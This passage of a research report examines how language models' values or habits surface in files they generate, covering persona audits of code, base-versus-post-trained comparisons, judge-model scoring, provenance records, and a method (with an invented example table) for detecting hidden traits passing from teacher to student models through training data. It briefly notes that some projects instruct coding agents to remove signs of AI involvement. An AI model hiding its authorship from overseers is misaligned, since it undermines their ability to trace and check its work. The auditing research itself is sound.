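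The real results followed this pattern. Seven models and two sets of problems make 14 combinations, or *cells*. The table gives the CodeBLEU results, corrected to limit false alarms from running many tests.

| Persona | Cells where it had the largest raw spread | Cells significant after shuffling | Median ratio | Median excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 12 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 1.00 | 0.021 points |
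| Occupation | 1 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 1.29 | 0.141 points |
| Gender | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 1.35 | 0.095 points |

Country looked by far the most important before the shuffling test, but its typical effect vanished afterwards. Occupation had the most consistent effect, though it was very small. In the six cells with complete data and high pass rates, its median excess was about a fifth of a line of code and a fiftieth of a comment line. Occupation had no significant effect on the pass rate in any of these cells.

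No occupation did consistently badly, either. The team ranked the occupations by pass rate in each of 12 complete cells, and the typical correlation between two rankings was 0.001. No occupation was in the bottom quarter in nine or more cells. Something about the occupation prompts changed how the models wrote, but the models did not share a bias against any particular occupation.

### What the audit could not separate

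In the gender result, the models may have reacted to the different nouns used for the persona rather than to the gender those nouns implied. When the team grouped the gender prompts by noun instead of gender, six of the 14 cells were significant, compared with seven for gender. The same doubt applies to the occupation prompts, because occupation names also differ in length and familiarity, though ten generic nouns used as a control produced significant differences in only two cells.

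Eren and colleagues also sent each exact prompt only once. Shuffling still fairly tests whether the labels matter overall, because each label covers many problems. But without repeats, nobody can tell how much of the remaining variation is random and how much is a reaction to small changes in wording. The team concludes that a causal test would need to phrase every identity in several ways and collect repeated answers to each phrasing.

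They also point out that they assigned the identities to the model, so the results don't show how it treats real users from those groups. The audit did not measure security or social harm. Short puzzles with fixed answers leave much less room for a norm to appear than a hiring schema does. The method would also work for schemas if a count, such as the number of required name fields, replaced the CodeBLEU score.

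### Which of the three causes is responsible?

A counterfactual test can show that a persona changes the code, but not why. Researchers need three further comparisons to separate trained values from habits learned from the corpus and reactions to the prompt.

Researchers could give a base model and its post-trained version the same file task. If both offered four gender options equally often, post-training would be an unlikely cause. If only the post-trained version did so, the habit would have come from post-training, either as a norm or as a side effect of training for something else.

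Only a few studies have done this with files. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, compared base models with versions from several stages of post-training on 108 open-ended programming tasks. They ran 32 programs per task and counted how many behaved differently. Training on preferences made the code more uniform in wording and structure, but far more of the programs ran, so the total variety of working behaviour increased. Among working programs alone, preference-trained models produced more repetition than models trained only on example answers. The design suits the question about values well, but the team measured how varied the programs were, not which values they reflected.

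*EPSVec* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared synthetic film reviews from the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B with human reviews. The post-trained model began its reviews in fewer ways than people did. A classifier trained on human reviews could tell the model's positive reviews from its negative ones almost perfectly, presumably because they lacked the mixed feelings common in human reviews. This is good evidence that post-training changes a synthetic dataset, but it covers only style and sentiment. The closest study of political leanings is Trhlik and Stenetorp's comparison of news articles from base and post-trained models.

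Base models are hard to test because they often ignore the task. In *Think Less, Label Better* (2025), only 3.4% of a base model's question-and-answer pairs were usable, compared with 76.9% for a smaller post-trained model. Scoring only the usable files would compare the base model's rare successes with the post-trained model's ordinary output. Giving both versions the same half-written file to complete, or a few fixed examples in the prompt, reduces the problem. But models copy any skew in those examples, so the examples must not contain the feature being tested.

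Comparing versions also doesn't show which stage of post-training caused a difference. To address this in their survey experiment, Liu and colleagues used balanced data in every stage before the last, so that most models entered the final stage with no strong lean. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) adds another safeguard by fine-tuning several copies of one model on identical data with different random seeds, which shows how much bias varies from randomness in training alone.

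Evidence from tasks other than writing files is mixed on how much post-training changes a model's biases. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) studied stereotypes in three model families and found that post-training changed their strength only modestly. Copying the relevant internal activity from a base model into its post-trained version, or the reverse, had much the same effect as copying it within one model. This suggests the stereotypes came from the pretraining text. But *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which used models in place of human annotators, found that post-training increased consistent errors in one direction. For one pair of 14-billion-parameter models, this error rose from 0.017 to 0.092. The studies measured different kinds of bias, and the second describes its evidence on the causes as soft.

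Older evidence also shows biased code from models with little or no training in conduct. The survey *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) reports that the bias score of CodeGen, an early code model, rose from 9.36% to 62.65% as its size increased from 350 million to 6.1 billion parameters. A model can therefore write biased code without post-training, though these tests used function names such as `find_disgusting_people`.

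**Different system prompts.** Researchers can run the same task with no system prompt, with a neutral one, and with prompts that support or oppose the suspected norm. A feature that appears only with a supportive prompt is a reaction to that prompt. Chen, Tang and Storer did part of this by varying how much choice GPT-4o had over sensitive attributes.

A feature that persists regardless of the prompt is harder to interpret. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained three models towards one side of six cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon chose that side by default on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at following an explicit instruction to take the other side, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer represented it. Strong post-training can therefore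 make a leaning persist despite contrary prompts, but base models barely respond to such prompts either, so persistence alone can't distinguish a trained value from a habit learned from the pretraining corpus.

The test format also mattered. Some of the partly trained models could no longer pick the opposing option in a multiple-choice test but could still argue for it in their own words. Multiple-choice results may therefore be a poor guide to what the same model would write in a file.

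Comparing a model's files with human files of the same kind helps test whether a feature reflects the model's values. If the feature is equally common in both, imitation is enough to explain it. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) provide the most complete example, though for stories. They collected 20,000 stories from four models and found at least one of 11 words, including "Elias" and "lighthouse", in 88.3% of them. "Elias" was about 900 times as common in these stories as in contemporary novels, and it was also rare in the web text used to train the open model OLMo 3.

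They then searched OLMo 3's post-training data. Only 3.8% of its stories contained any of the words, so simple imitation of this data doesn't explain the habit either. The share was 3.0% in the stage that uses example answers, 8.0% in the preference stage and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning stage. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that alignment steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving the lighthouse stories as a safe choice. They haven't tested this, but it would mean that a norm about what to avoid had also produced a default kind of story.

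Researchers can compare a model's output with human data, but the result can depend on which data they choose. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared the five most common names in generated stories with the top five in birth registers. The lists had no name in common except in French, where Leo ranked first in both, though its share was 16.6% in the stories and 0.7% in the register. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) shows that the distance between a set of Korean personas and the real population depends on which month's statistics researchers use and how those statistics define the population.

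The human baseline for code is changing. *code_transformed* (2025) found that naming styles on GitHub were moving towards those that models tend to use. Researchers could use code from before AI assistants became common, but that would miss later changes in human practice, such as the move from "whitelist" to "allowlist", so it would be safer to use two human samples from different periods.

No study in the table makes all three comparisons and also measures a value.

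| Study | Files | Base and post-trained versions | Different prompts | Human corpus | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shypula and colleagues | Programs | Yes | Three templates | No | Variety |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Film reviews | Yes | No | Yes | Style and sentiment |
| Hamilton and Mimno | Stories | No | Minor rewording | Yes | Recurring words |
| Chen, Tang and Storer | Decision functions | No | Yes | No | Use of sensitive attributes |
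| Eren and colleagues | Programs | No | Yes | No | Form and correctness |

### How should the files be scored?

As the studies of scoring functions showed, running the code tests only the cases someone tries, while reading its logic can miss a rule written in an unexpected form. Both methods can miss a rule that uses a postcode as a stand-in for race. Running the code also doesn't test comments or variable names, since they don't affect the result. Where possible, researchers should use both methods and inspect the files where the results differ.

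For comments, biographies and other prose, most studies use another model as the judge, which costs little but adds the judge's own errors. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* had two judges score the same text, and they agreed on the direction of a bias shift in 32 of 40 cases. Because both judges found mostly positive shifts, they would have agreed in about 26 of the 40 by chance (calculated for this report from the published counts).

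Irrelevant features can also affect judges' decisions. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added typing and punctuation errors to answers without changing their content, and found that these errors can create apparent bias in the judges' results. This is a particular risk when comparing a base model with a post-trained one, whose text is usually tidier. People should therefore check a random sample of the judge's decisions from each condition, without knowing which condition a file came from. A single overall accuracy figure, like the one for CrowdStrike's judge, is not enough.

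Researchers can compare a model with competing models when there is no neutral standard, as with political framing. Arbabi and Kerschbaum did this with DeepSeek-R1, and kept the judges out of the comparison group to avoid bias. This method can find how one model differs from the others, but it can't detect a leaning that they all share.

### Tracing a file after release

Once a file is in use, researchers may not know whether a model wrote it, or which one. One clue is the names that models often give to made-up people. Brzozowski and Chung used such names to find invented experts on the web. The names can also suggest when a file was written. An earlier generation of Claude models often used "Elena Rodriguez", but that name had disappeared from the tested versions' output by October 2025, while "Elena Vasquez" persisted.

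An earlier project led by Brzozowski traced such a name into other models. It compared the output probabilities of fine-tuned models with those of the originals to recover what fine-tuning had added. The name Elena Rodriguez appeared in models trained on five unrelated subjects, because Claude Sonnet had written the training data for all of them. A default name in synthetic data was therefore detectable in the models trained on that data.

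Names are weak evidence about any single file, because real people share them and the names models use most often change. A name can also help identify a file's probable author, but it isn't evidence of that author's values. Coding style is even weaker evidence. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) found that Python function names averaged 15.99 characters in repositories with detected AI contributions and 13.69 in the others. But the two groups of repositories may differ in many other ways, and their name lengths probably overlap too much to classify individual files.

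*Provenance records*, which document how a dataset was made, would make most of this investigation unnecessary. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes a system for generating synthetic data, recommends keeping the prompts, model names, quality scores and rejected examples. The rejected examples matter because a filter can introduce a bias that the teacher's full output did not have. If the hiring app's 500 applicants came with such a record, a researcher could generate them again with a different model or prompt and see what changed.

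Records of how data was generated are often incomplete. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026) audited synthetic speech data and found that information from earlier stages of generation was missing. It argues that researchers need to know how an item was generated before they can attribute a model's behaviour to it.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template includes a section on synthetic data, where developers name the models that generated it. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. Enforcement didn't begin until August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027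 to comply. Even a complete summary covers a model's training as a whole, so it won't show who wrote a particular schema or test dataset. Any record also depends on honest reporting, and some projects instruct their coding agents to remove signs of AI involvement.

### Did the trait pass, or did the student just drift?

The last step is to check whether a student model trained on the file has taken on the teacher's trait. Fine-tuning on almost any data can change a model's answers, so the owl experiment included a control student for comparison. A *confusion matrix* extends this comparison to several traits at once.

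Researchers choose a list of traits, create one teacher for each and train one student on each teacher's data. They then test every student for every trait. The table shows invented results, given as percentage-point changes from the model before training.

| Student's teacher preferred | Change for owls | Change for cats | Change for dolphins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | +12 | +6 | +3 |
| Cats | +4 | +14 | +3 |
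| Dolphins | +4 | +6 | +11 |

The cat-loving teacher's student gained 14 points for cats, but the other two students gained 6 points without any such teacher. Those 6 points are ordinary drift, and only the remaining 8 are evidence of transfer. With real, noisier data, researchers can fit the model

*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *r*ᵢ + *c*ⱼ + γ*d*ᵢⱼ + noise

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is the change in student *i* for trait *j*, μ is a general baseline, *r*ᵢ is any shift in student *i* across all traits, and *c*ⱼ is any shift in trait *j* across all students. *d*ᵢⱼ is 1 when the student's teacher had that trait and 0 otherwise, so γ measures the extra change on the diagonal of the table. In this example, γ is 8. If γ is clearly above zero, traits are passing from teachers to students.

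The method also discourages researchers from reporting only the traits that passed. They should fix the list of traits in advance and drop one only if it fails to change the teacher's own behaviour. The work grows quickly, since 20 traits require 20 students and 400 tests, but researchers can skip some of the tests that check a student for a trait other than its teacher's.

Because γ is an average, it can be positive when one trait passes strongly and the rest don't pass at all. The analysis can also underestimate transfer when traits are related. If an owl-loving teacher also makes its student like eagles, the change for eagles is counted as drift. The analysis can't detect the transfer of traits that aren't on the list.

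The method could also use tests other than questions about animals. For example, researchers could create teachers with different norms about hiring, have them write code unrelated to hiring, and train a student on each teacher's files. Each cell would show how often the scoring functions a student wrote followed one of those norms, such as ignoring sex or penalising employment gaps.
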